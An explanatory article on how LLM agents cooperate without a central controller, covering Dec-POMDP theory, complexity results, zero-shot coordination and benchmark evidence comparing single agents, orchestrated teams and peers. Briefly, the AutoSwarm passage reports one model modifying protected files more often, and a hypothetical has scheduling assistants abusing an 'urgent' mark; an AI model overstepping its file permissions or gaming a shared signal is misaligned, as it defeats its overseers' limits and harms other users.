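# Building AI agents that cooperate without central control: methods, failures and evidence

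## What it means to cooperate without a controller

Cooperation without central control means that several agents work together while each decides for itself, using its own information. Economists studied such groups in team theory, and artificial intelligence researchers later did the same for robots, spacecraft and software. The question now also applies to LLM agents, which use a large language model (LLM) to choose actions, use tools such as an email account or a calendar, and act on the results over many steps. Developers who run several LLM agents often add an orchestrator, a central agent or program that assigns tasks and collects the results. A decentralised system has no orchestrator, either because its designers prefer to do without one or because the agents belong to different people or firms and none can give orders to the rest.

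### One meeting, two calendars

Suppose Ana and Ben want to meet next week, and each asks an LLM agent to arrange it. Each agent sees only its own user's calendar. The agents exchange messages, and at the end each writes an entry into its user's calendar. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) built nearly this case as a test environment in *Inter-Agent Influence*. Two agents have at most twelve turns to negotiate a slot for their users, whose preferred slots clash.

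A single assistant that could see both calendars would pick an hour free on both. Splitting the job between two assistants creates four difficulties: each has only part of the information, each makes its own decisions, they may never have worked together, and their interests may differ. Small changes to the example isolate each one.

In the easiest version, Ana and Ben will take any hour that suits both, and their assistants are copies of one product. Even then, neither assistant can see whether its own free slots are free on the other side. They could swap whole calendars, but a calendar may contain a medical appointment or a job interview that its owner would rather keep private. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM agents under this restriction with five calendars. The agents had to agree on a 20-minute window that suited everyone, without any of them disclosing its complete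 calendar. Each of the 200 tasks had between two and five such windows. In free conversation, the four models tested succeeded in between 1% and 22.5% of the tasks. When the agents also kept a structured record of available, proposed and rejected slots, and followed a fixed procedure of search, proposal and vote, they succeeded in between 42% and 63.5%. None of the four was a leading model of 2026, so these success rates are a poor guide to the best current systems. The gains are more informative, because the record alone added between 15 and 27 percentage points for three of the four models. This suggests that a good part of the failure came from losing track of the conversation rather than from the privacy of the calendars.

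A single agent can gather missing information and then make the decision itself. In a dataset from *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), one agent arranges meetings for a whole group. Everyone states their availability at the outset in 108 scenarios, and the agent has to ask for it in another 108. Ana and Ben have two agents making decisions, which makes coordination difficult even if both agents know both calendars. Suppose everyone is free on Tuesday at ten and Wednesday at ten. Each assistant writes its own calendar entry, and a meeting exists only if the entries match. If one assistant reads the last message as a settled plan and the other reads it as one proposal among several, Ana and Ben may turn up on different days.

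*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) requires this separate commitment. After a phase of messages, every agent submits its own calendar changes, and a meeting counts only if all of its participants put it in the same slot and all earlier meetings remain consistent. Each meeting involved three of the five agents, the calendars had sixteen slots, and every task was built to have a solution. The seven models scheduled between 77% and 93% of their meetings when every displaced appointment carried the same penalty, and between 77% and 84% when the penalties varied. Independent decisions may not be the only cause of the failures, because the calendars were also private and agents running on different models played in the same game.

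Whether agents can coordinate without communicating depends partly on which models they are paired with. Two copies of a scheduling assistant that always picks the earliest shared free hour would choose the same meeting time. If one were replaced by another firm's assistant, which picks the latest free hour to leave time for preparation, they would choose different times, even though both rules are reasonable. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) describe a starker case in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, in which robots swerve to avoid a collision. Robots that train together learn to swerve to the same side, but the side is a matter of chance, so robots from separate training runs crash half the time.

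So far Ana and Ben have wanted the same thing. Now let Ana prefer mornings and Ben afternoons. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) scores an assistant in this version of the task with the formula

$$r = \frac{v(t) - v_{\min}}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}}$$

where $v(t)$ is the value to Ana of the agreed slot $t$, $v_{\max}$ is the value to her of the best slot that both people have free, and $v_{\min}$ is the value to her of the free slot that Ben likes most. Any slot that both have free completes the task. But an assistant that accepts Ben's favourite scores 0, exactly as it would if no meeting took place. Opposed preferences also make the other difficulties worse: Ana's assistant now has a reason to keep quiet about her free Thursday afternoon, and Ben's assistant has a reason to doubt what it hears.

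### The standard model and what it leaves out

Researchers usually model cooperative problems of this kind as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Partially observable" means that each agent sees only part of the situation. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and actions. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) lists the parts of the model, which fit the meeting example as follows.

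| Part of the model | Meaning | In the meeting example |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | A finite set of decision-makers | The two assistants |
| States, $S$ | Everything that matters about the situation at one moment, seen or unseen | Both calendars and the messages so far |
| Actions, $A_i$ | What agent $i$ can do at each step | Send a message, write an entry, wait |
| Transitions, $T(s, a, s')$ | The probability that the agents' joint action $a$ turns state $s$ into $s'$ | An entry fills a slot |
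| Observations, $O_i$, with their probabilities | What agent $i$ perceives after each step | Its own calendar and any incoming message |
| Reward, $R(s, a)$ | One number for the whole team | 1 for a valid meeting, otherwise 0 |
| Horizon, $H$, or discount, $\gamma$ | The number of steps, or a factor that makes later rewards count for less | Twelve turns |

Since no agent sees the state, each relies on its history, the sequence of its own actions and observations. A local policy assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every history one agent can have. A joint policy is a set of local policies, one per agent, and its value is the total reward the team can expect from following it. Solving a Dec-POMDP means finding the joint policy with the highest value.

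This definition includes divided information and independent decisions, since each agent receives separate observations and acts only on its own history. It excludes differing interests because all the agents share one reward. Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, state this assumption explicitly for their version of the model, in which agents are selfless and have no goals other than the team's. When agents have their own goals, researchers use stochastic games, a broader family of models in which each agent can have its own reward.

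A Dec-POMDP can describe a task faced by agents that have never met, but its standard solution is a joint policy that somebody chooses as a whole, fitting each agent's part to the others. This presupposes that the agents received their parts before they met. Pynadath and Tambe also assume that all team members believe the same model of the task, believe that the others believe it, and so on. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold for assistants from two different firms.

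### Why the problem is hard even in theory

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) worked out how the difficulty grows when control is split in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, which first appeared in 2000. They studied the problem of deciding whether any joint policy for a Dec-POMDP can reach a target expected reward in a given finite number of steps. With two or more agents, this problem is NEXP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest in NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer could guess an answer and check it in exponential time. No algorithm can solve all cases in polynomial time (time that grows as a fixed power of the size of the problem), and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time.

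The single-agent versions are easier. If the agent sees the whole state, the problem is P-complete, so it can be solved in polynomial time. If the agent sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and the known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case.

The proof shows where the extra difficulty comes from. It uses a tiling puzzle, in which a large square grid must be covered with tiles of given types so that all neighbouring tiles fit. Bernstein and colleagues turned this puzzle into a task for two agents. The environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent, and each agent then names a tile for its square without communicating. The team loses a point if the two squares are the same and the tiles differ, if the squares are neighbours and the tiles clash, or if the corner square gets the wrong tile. A single agent that saw both squares could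 simply pick two tiles that fit, but two agents can be sure of never losing a point only if they hold identical, complete and consistent plans for the entire grid. The grid can be enormous even when the task is short, because naming a square in binary digits takes few steps. For a grid of about a million columns and a million rows, the task lasts some 80 steps, while the plan covers about a trillion squares.

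Amato shows the scale of the problem by counting policies. With two actions, two possible observations and five steps, one agent has $2^{32}$ deterministic policies, about 4.3 billion, and two agents have $2^{64}$ combinations. The count alone does not explain the gap between central and decentralised control, because a central controller that received both agents' observations would have even more policies to choose from, $4^{1024}$ by the same arithmetic. But the controller could work backwards from the last step, picking the best action for each history separately. Two agents cannot do this, because the best action after one agent's history depends on what its partner does after histories that the agent never sees.

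Communication can close the gap, but only under strict conditions. Pynadath and Tambe proved that if messages carry no penalty and arrive instantly and without error, the team does best when every agent reports everything it observes, and planning becomes no harder than for a single agent. If messages carry a penalty, the problem is as hard in the worst case as it is without communication. Some restricted problems are also easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) proves that the problem is NP-complete, which is still hard but well below NEXP, when the team's combined observations reveal the state and no agent affects another's part of the world or influences what another observes.

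| Problem (finite number of steps) | Complexity |
|---|---|
| One agent, sees the whole state | P-complete |
| One agent, sees part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents, separate observations, no messages or costly ones | NEXP-complete |
| The same agents with free and perfect messages | PSPACE-complete |
| Free and perfect messages, and the combined observations reveal the state | P-complete |
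| Combined observations reveal the state, and the agents do not affect one another's part of it | NP-complete |

These results concern the best possible joint policy, guaranteed for every problem that fits the definition, including contrived ones, so they don't settle how well Ana's and Ben's assistants can cooperate. They do rule out a general, efficient way to convert any decentralised problem into a single-agent one. Even a "P-complete" problem can be hard in practice, because the number of states may be impractically large. But a good policy for a particular problem may be easy to find. In one of CalBench's conventional protocols, each participant sends the initiator a penalty for every slot, and the initiator picks the slot with the lowest total. This works well but reveals a lot of private information. Tasks with no final step are harder, because no algorithm can find the exact optimum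 for every problem. Even for these tasks, *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) presents a method that comes within any chosen distance of the optimum in finite time and memory.

### Partners who train together and partners who do not

The complexity results leave open who computes the joint policy. Bernstein and colleagues had in mind a central planner that works out the whole policy beforehand and gives each agent its part. Agents can therefore be developed under central control and still be decentralised in use. A developer may train a team with a program that sees every agent's observations, then release the agents to act on their own. Amato calls this centralised training for decentralised execution. Under central control in use, by contrast, each agent's action can depend on what all the others see at the moment of acting. If one firm trained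 Ana's and Ben's assistants together, the pair would be decentralised in use, even though they had been trained to work with each other.

Two kinds of test tell these situations apart. In self-play, an agent works with a copy of itself, in training or in testing. In cross-play, agents that different people developed separately, or that come from separate training runs, meet only at test time. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, define the cross-play score of two agents $i$ and $j$ as

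$$J(i,j) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi_i^1, \pi_j^2)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi_j^1, \pi_i^2)\big]}{2}$$

Here $\pi_i^1$ is agent $i$'s policy in the first role, such as the assistant who sends the invitation, and $\pi_j^2$ is agent $j$'s policy in the second role, such as the assistant who answers. $J$ is a pair's expected total reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the policies that the agents might produce. The two terms cover both assignments of roles. If a pair arranged 80% of its meetings when Ana's assistant invited and 40% when Ben's did, its score would be 0.6, and a test with only Ana's assistant inviting would have missed the weakness.

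The line between the two tests is harder to draw for LLM agents, because a language model can take on a new task from a written description without being trained on it. Hayler and colleagues count two instances of the same model with the same prompt as self-play, because a provider may have tuned its model to work with copies of itself. They found that even these copies are not guaranteed to be compatible, and that current models often fail when paired with different models.

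Agents can score well with partners they trained with and badly with strangers, as a simple game shows. Two players each choose one of ten unlabelled levers without communicating, and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together will settle on one of the nine and score 1 in self-play. If they are then paired with agents from another training run, which settled on one of the nine at random, the expected score drops to one in nine, about 0.11. Two players who had reasoned about meeting a stranger would both choose the tenth lever, the only one that stands out, and score 0.9. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used this game to introduce zero-shot coordination, which means succeeding with an independently developed partner at the first meeting, without prior communication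 or practice together. They imagined several designers, such as rival makers of self-driving cars, who may agree beforehand on a general method for training their agents but not on the strategies it produces. Treutlein and colleagues later showed that agreeing on a method still leaves room for arbitrary choices, in the rule the method uses to break ties. They proposed that the designers should share only high-level ideas, and no code, parameters or random seeds.

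Ad hoc teamwork is an older problem closely related to zero-shot coordination. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) defines it as building agents that cooperate "on the fly" without prior coordination such as joint training or a common communication protocol. An ad hoc agent usually has time to watch its teammates and adapt to them, whereas in pure zero-shot coordination it plays one episode with a fixed policy. Ad hoc teammates may be any agents, including ones with odd habits, while a zero-shot partner has also prepared to play with a stranger. This difference reverses the right choice in the lever game. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an agent preparing to play with a crowd of self-play agents should choose at random among the nine levers that pay 1, since none of those agents ever chooses the tenth. According to *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), language models extend the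 ad hoc problem to partners who adapt to each other in ordinary, unstructured language.

### What partners share, and what pulls them apart

Most cooperating parties start with something in common, unlike players in the lever game. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, compare conversation to a piano duet: the players must play the same piece and keep time with each other. Both require common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the players hold mutually. If a meeting is at noon, Ana's assistant and Ben's must each believe that it is, and each must be able to count on the other believing it and meaning the same time zone. Establishing common ground is called grounding. One party presents something and the other gives evidence of having understood it, and only then can both rely on it. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*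 (2026) describes how people look for positive evidence of understanding, such as an acknowledgement or a relevant reply, and how pairs who work together develop their own ways of referring to things, which makes their communication more efficient. Language models seem to skip some of this grounding. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Shaikh and colleagues in which models made fewer checks for understanding than humans did and tended to presume common ground.

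A convention is an arbitrary choice that works only because everyone makes the same one, such as which side of the road to drive on. Scheduling has many conventions, including who proposes the first slot, whether a tentative hold blocks an hour, and whether silence means consent. Partners with enough common ground can settle on a convention by talking, but partners without it may each follow a different one and not notice until the meeting fails.

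Better understanding does not help if the parties gain by working against each other. Ana and Ben's quarrel over mornings and afternoons is a mixed-motive setting, one in which interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both want the meeting, but at different times. A social dilemma is a mixed-motive setting in which each party gains by defecting but all lose if everyone does. Suppose assistants in an office can mark their owners' meetings as urgent, and urgent meetings get the best slots. If two assistants use the mark honestly, each owner gets a benefit of, say, 3. If one marks everything urgent while the other stays honest, its owner gets 4 and the other owner gets 0. If both mark everything urgent, the mark carries no information and each owner gets 1. Each assistant does better for its owner by marking everything urgent, whatever the other does, so two assistants that serve their owners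 faithfully can end up with 1 each instead of 3, even if both can see every calendar in the office.

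## Deciding whether independent agents are needed

Before working out how to make independent agents cooperate, a designer should ask whether the job needs them. An office that owned all its scheduling assistants, for example, could end the abuse of the urgent mark by replacing them with one agent that sees every calendar. That agent would not have to outbid other agents or guess what they will do next.

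The main options are a single agent, an orchestrator that directs subordinate agents, and a group of peers that talk to each other directly with none in charge. It also helps to compare each option with a set of agents that attempt the same job without any contact. If such a set does as well as the peers, the peers' advantage over a single agent came from the number of attempts rather than from their messages.

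Sometimes the designer has to use independent agents. Rival firms will rarely let one agent read both firms' calendars. A hospital may have no legal right to send patient records to an outside agent. A robot that loses its radio link in a mine has to act on what it knows until the link returns. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues go further and treat real-world deployments as distributed and multi-agent by nature. Even so, a designer can often limit the separation. A firm can run one agent for all its own staff and negotiate only with outsiders, and two firms can let a neutral scheduler see only their free hours. In many other jobs, such as fixing a program or researching a company, separation is optional, and the experiments below give some idea of its disadvantages.

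### The case for a single agent

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from information theory. Let $Y$ be the correct answer to a question, $C$ everything a single agent has in front of it, and $M$ the messages that members of a team write from $C$ and pass to each other. Rewriting information cannot add anything to it, so

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

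where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It follows that the best possible single agent makes no more errors than the best possible team. Whatever rule the team uses to get from messages to an answer, a single agent could write the same messages to itself and apply the same rule.

The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of $C$. Language models don't, especially when the context is long or full of irrelevant text, and once the single agent fails to use some of $C$, the inequality no longer determines whether it or the team should perform better. The argument also covers only teams that work from information the single agent already has. If team members search the web or run programs, they may find facts that a lone agent would never have found.

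Tran and Kiela's experiments stay close to these assumptions. They compared a single agent with five team designs, using four models and no tools, on questions that require linking several facts. The single agent and each team had the same cap on thinking tokens, the units of text a model produces while reasoning. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% correct, and the best team design, a debate between two agents, averaged 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 42.6% and the best team 42.3%, although the single agent used far fewer of its available tokens. Teams were clearly ahead only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

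The errors suggest why splitting the work hurt. With one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a chain of workers considered about twice as many people, places and things as the single agent did, but it tended to drift away from the question. Of the questions that only one of the two systems got right, the single agent got 124 and the chain got 72. Tran and Kiela then deliberately damaged the context given to another model, Qwen3-30B. The chain did better than the single agent when they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones, but not when they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic.

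These are nearly ideal conditions for one agent, because everything it needs is in front of it or in its memory from the start. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) at Google and MIT tested nine models on jobs in which agents must act and gather information as they go. They ran 260 combinations of model, task set and design. They gave each design the same total limit on reasoning rounds, so each member of a team had fewer rounds than a lone agent. The average success rates for five of the six task sets were as follows.

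| Task set | One agent | Orchestrator | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analysing companies) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information across websites) | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Workbench (common office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported software faults) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| PlanCraft (crafting objects in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

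The task matters far more here than whether the agents have an orchestrator or work as peers, since those two setups stay within five points of each other in every row. The small differences on SWE-bench Verified mean little because each combination ran on only 20 problems.

Records of the runs show why teams did best on the finance tasks and worst in PlanCraft. To craft a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone to the grid and crafts the wall. An orchestrated team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, though the first two jobs took no time and only the third was necessary. In the finance tasks, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third assessed the effect on operations, and none had to wait for the others.

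Kim and colleagues also offer a rule of thumb: extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. They derive it from a regression in which the effect of adding agents is roughly

$$0.040 - 0.236\,P$$

where $P$ is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect reaches zero at $P = 0.17$, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. But the 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the second number were exact, the crossing point could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to almost 0.7 above it. There are exceptions on both sides, too. Peers gained on Workbench, where the single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time, and orchestrated teams fell from 34.4% to 27.8% on the sixth task set, Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line jobs. The regression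 is better at ranking designs than at predicting scores. It picked the best design in 87% of the combinations held back for testing but explained only about 37% of the variation in performance.

Kim and colleagues also estimate that errors grew 17.2-fold among agents without contact, 7.8-fold among peers and 4.4-fold under an orchestrator, which could catch mistakes before combining the results. These factors come from analysing the text that agents produced as they worked. But the teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent, and error growth had no significant effect on performance once the regression controlled for the other measures.

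Both studies mostly used models from 2025 or earlier, which had little preparation for working in groups. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in September 2026 that earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, so teams of newer models may lose less performance when they coordinate.

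### The case for peers

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, makes one of the broadest claims for letting agents organise themselves. She carried out more than 25,000 task runs with groups of 4 to 256 agents on invented business problems, such as planning a change of security systems, and a separate language model graded the answers on a scale from 0.25 to 1. Her main comparison was between four procedures:

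- Coordinator: one agent assigns roles, and the others work in parallel.
- Sequential: agents take turns in a fixed order. Each reads the finished work of those before it, then chooses its own role or sits out.
- Broadcast: all agents announce the role they intend to take, then make their final decisions.
- Shared: all agents decide at the same moment, with only a record of who did what in earlier tasks.

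With eight agents, the sequential procedure scored 0.724, the coordinator 0.640, broadcast 0.510 and shared 0.503. With sixteen agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the sequential procedure scored 0.875 and the coordinator 0.767, a gain of 14%. The gain was about 12% with two other models.

The agents with the most freedom therefore came last. Dochkina attributes this to duplicated roles, because the agents could not see one another's current work. Her results favour letting agents choose their roles if they can see finished work and someone else has fixed the order. They are weaker evidence against orchestrators in general, because her orchestrator made a single plan at the start, whereas many check results and reassign work. The experiment also has no solo baseline, the score of one agent given all the information and all the work. In the sequential procedure each agent builds on everything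 before it, so one agent that revised its own draft sixteen times might have done just as well. Adding agents also makes the job slower, because they wait their turn.

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search for security flaws in which peers had much more freedom. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, separate virtual machines and a shared forum, and asked them to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent made the final decision on whether each flaw was new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic assigned other agents to particular sections of the code and had them work without communicating with each other.

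With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The gap is smaller per million tokens, at about 10 flaws against 3. The coordinating agents could also search anywhere, and roughly half of the flaws they found were outside the core code, where the separate agents could not search. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw.

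This comparison suggests that the coordinating agents were good at deciding where to look, but it does not show that talking made them better at finding flaws in a given piece of code. They built their own tools, and some specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic might have got some of the same benefit by letting the separate agents choose where to look too, but it did not test that. The coordinating agents missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found, so a security team with enough money would do best to run both.

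Bug hunting also suits agents working as peers because an agent that misses a bug does not spoil the others' work. But when Anthropic asked groups of agents to build an online fantasy game, whose parts depend on each other, the games were bad. Making one agent chief executive and telling the rest to take assignments from it made little difference.

Larger groups may do better on long projects. Understanding AI describes a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, in which teams outscored single agents on certain benchmarks, even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources. In one case, only a team completed the task. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents can check their progress, though the paper covers only a few examples.

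*Agensh* (2026) reports how well different numbers of agents reproduced existing software in six hours, scored by the share of tests that their version passed. Averaged over five programs, one agent scored 19.3%, 8 agents 20.7%, 32 agents 26.5% and 128 agents 28.8%. Because the time limit was the same for all, 128 agents had up to 128 times as much working time as one. The result therefore shows what a group can do before a deadline, but not whether spending the same money another way would have achieved more.

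### What changes when the cost is equal

A fairer test gives both sides the same number of agent-hours. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports such a test on a machine-learning problem called Graph Node Classification. A single agent averaged 52.0 points after six hours and 52.7 after twelve, so doubling its time barely helped. Two agents that shared a forum for six hours averaged 57.4 points. But the better of two agents that never communicated averaged 57.6, so the gain came from the second attempt and not from working together.

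At larger budgets, it is less clear whether teams or separate agents do better. With 120 agent-hours, the best result from several two-agent teams scored 75.5 points, compared with 71.4 for the best of the separate six-hour agents. But there were only ten team runs, and curves fitted to the same data put the separate agents slightly ahead, by 71.6 to 69.8.

Teams had a clearer advantage in *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), where the agents had to improve a set of routes across a map and each team member saw only its own part. The team reached the target in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 32 for a single agent that saw everything and 31 for the best of three single agents. The team cost about 40% more per run than a single agent. On a larger version with two floors, the team met both targets in 19 runs, compared with 9 for the single agent and 16 for the best of six single agents. The single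 agent had all the information, so in theory it should have done at least as well as the team, but it struggled with the size of the task. Tran and Kiela's inequality doesn't establish which side should do better in that situation.

Often the benefit of using several agents is speed. *RoboTeam* (2026) tested agents that controlled groups of robot arms. Four designs, one with a single agent and three with several, were tested with the model gpt-6.1-sol, and all four eventually completed between 27 and 29 tasks. Within six hours, the designs with several agents had completed 22 or 23 tasks, while the single agent had completed 14. On the largest groups of arms, the typical task took the single agent 22 hours and an orchestrated team 5.5 hours.

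But teams can also be slower. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), a lead agent with four or five workers outscored a solo agent on programming tasks but cost more and took longer.

### How much each extra agent adds

The largest gains tend to come from the first few agents. Understanding AI reports that in the system card (Anthropic's technical report) for Claude Opus 5.5, performance improved most between one agent and ten, and much less after that. With two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

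Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, describes this pattern with a measure that economists use for human teams. If $n$ agents work on a job, they finish it

$$n^{\lambda}$$

times as fast as one agent. When $\lambda = 1$ the job divides perfectly, and ten agents finish ten times as fast. When $\lambda = 0$ the extra agents are useless. The total work, counted in agent-hours, rises by a factor of $n/n^{\lambda} = n^{1-\lambda}$. Understanding AI reports that Ord puts $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, close to economists' estimates for people. The formula then gives these results.

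| | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.6$ | $\lambda = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents: times faster | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Ten agents: times the total work | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| A hundred agents: times faster | 10 | 16 | 25 |
| A hundred agents: times the total work | 10 | 6.3 | 4.0 |

Suppose a job takes one agent 40 hours and costs $400 at $10 an hour. At $\lambda = 0.6$, ten agents finish in about 10 hours for $1,000, and a hundred finish in about two and a half hours for $2,500. Going from one agent to ten saves 30 hours and costs about $20 for each hour saved. Going from ten to a hundred saves another seven and a half hours, at about $200 for each hour saved. The higher price may be worth paying for a company whose website is down, but may not be for one that needs a report by Friday.

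The exponent probably varies with the job and the size of the group. A task with a long chain of dependent steps cannot finish faster than that chain, however many agents join, so an exponent estimated on smaller groups may be too optimistic for very large ones. Better training could have the opposite effect.

There is little evidence from the largest groups. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, but did not test whether fewer would have been enough. Understanding AI quotes Brown as saying that he had no evidence that all 10,000 were necessary. He credited the underlying model, and said the use of many agents deserved less than 10% of the credit.

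### Matching the design to the task

A single agent can struggle with a long job even when it has all the information. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) found that single agents devoted at most 14% of their output to checking, mainly at the end. The agents also kept the history of every duty in one context, which may have made earlier decisions harder to find. This is a reason to give checking to a separate agent with its own context, although about a quarter of the runs with the most checking still failed.

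*AutoSwarm* (2026) combines assigned responsibilities with review of the shared work. On long command-line tasks, it raised the pass rates of three models by 10 to 15 percentage points, though with only two runs per model. One of the three, MiniMax-M3, also modified protected files more often, so dividing the work does not by itself keep agents within their limits.

The evidence on when to split a job is stronger than the evidence on whether the resulting team needs an orchestrator. With that limitation in mind, these are the features to look for when deciding whether a job needs independent agents.

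| Feature of the task | Design it favours |
|---|---|
| Each step depends on the last, and one context can hold the information | One agent |
| One good answer is enough, and comparing several attempts is cheap | Several agents without contact |
| The parts are clear from the start, and their results need combining or checking | An orchestrator with subordinates |
| Promising places to look emerge during the work, and each find stands on its own | Peers |
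| Separate owners, private data or unreliable links keep information apart | Peers, even if one agent would do better |

By these criteria, scheduling Ana and Ben's meeting is a job for one agent. The task is short, the information would fit on a page, and splitting the work would only add the risk of mismatched entries. But Ana and Ben need two assistants because each wants one that answers to them and keeps their calendar private.

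## Sharing information and reaching a common understanding

Suppose Ben can only meet on Thursday afternoon. Ana's assistant knows that she is free then, but Ben's does not. Ana's assistant has to notice that Ben's lacks this information, express it in terms that Ben's will interpret the same way, and check that it was understood. One of the two assistants then has to combine it with Ben's calendar. LLM agents fail at each of these steps.

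### Half a maze each

*The Collaboration Gap*, a study from the Swiss university EPFL and Microsoft Research, tested all of these steps together. It covered 32 models from ten developers, none later than 2025; the newest were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4. The mazes were 6-by-6 grids with walls on 30% of the cells and routes of about seven to nine steps. Each of two agents received a copy of the map with roughly half the cells hidden, and the two copies together showed the whole maze. The agents talked in ordinary language for up to 50 turns. They had to agree on each move of one cell, and stepping into a wall ended the game. The researchers prescribed no format except a phrase for announcing that the agents had finished, so the agents had to work out for themselves how to describe the maze.

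Each model also solved mazes alone, in one condition with the complete map and in another with both half-maps side by side. The second condition is the fairer solo baseline, because it includes the work of merging two maps but leaves out the partner. A separate model, GPT-4.1, read each conversation and extracted the agreed route, which the researchers scored as

$$\frac{a-b}{a}$$

where $a$ is the length of the shortest route from start to goal and $b$ is the distance that remains from the last valid position. Agents that stop two steps short on an eight-step route score 0.75.

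Half of the models solved nearly every maze alone when they had the complete map. About a third did significantly worse with two half-maps, and almost all did worse still when they had to work with a copy of themselves. The results for some of these pairs follow.

| Model, paired with a copy of itself | Average score | Mazes solved completely |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok-4 | 0.92 | 84% |
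| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.85 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Grok-3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1% |

Misunderstanding may not explain the whole drop. A solo agent could review its full route after writing it out, whereas a pair was committed to each step as soon as both agents agreed. The grading also lowered some models' scores. A few Claude Sonnet 4 pairs split up to explore the maze separately. The rules did not forbid this, but the grading program counted it as failure.

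The gap varies between language models. GPT-5 barely lost performance in pairs, even on 8-by-8 and 10-by-10 mazes, where the other strong models tested became considerably worse. Small distilled models, which developers train to imitate a larger model at lower cost, were at the other extreme. GPT-5 nano scored only 0.38 with a copy of itself. A 6-by-6 maze is probably too easy to separate the leading models of 2026, but it still shows how weaker ones go wrong.

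### Noticing what the partner lacks

The maze makes this step easy, because each agent can see which cells are missing from its map and knows that its partner has a different copy. Agents often lack such cues. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same three strengths of the first candidate. The second candidate has four strengths, and each agent knows a different one. The first candidate therefore looks better to every agent, even though the second has more strengths. The group will choose correctly only if the agents realise that they should mention strengths nobody else has brought up.

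Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Anthropic gave groups of four agents problems of this kind about hiring, investments and buying property, and had them vote after a discussion. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running on Claude Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority about 85% of the time, compared with between 17% and 36% for groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so weighing the facts was not the difficulty. Tossing one coin for the whole group would have been right half the time, so groups running on most of the models did worse than chance, even after discussion.

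Human groups fail in the same way. People either withhold a fact that only they know or drop it once the others seem to agree. Votes alone don't show which of these happened among the agents, or whether an agent spoke up and the others ignored it. Anthropic found that more intelligent models performed better, and Mythos 5's large lead suggests that the low scores will not persist. But making agents more willing to believe a lone dissenter would also make them easier to mislead with a false report.

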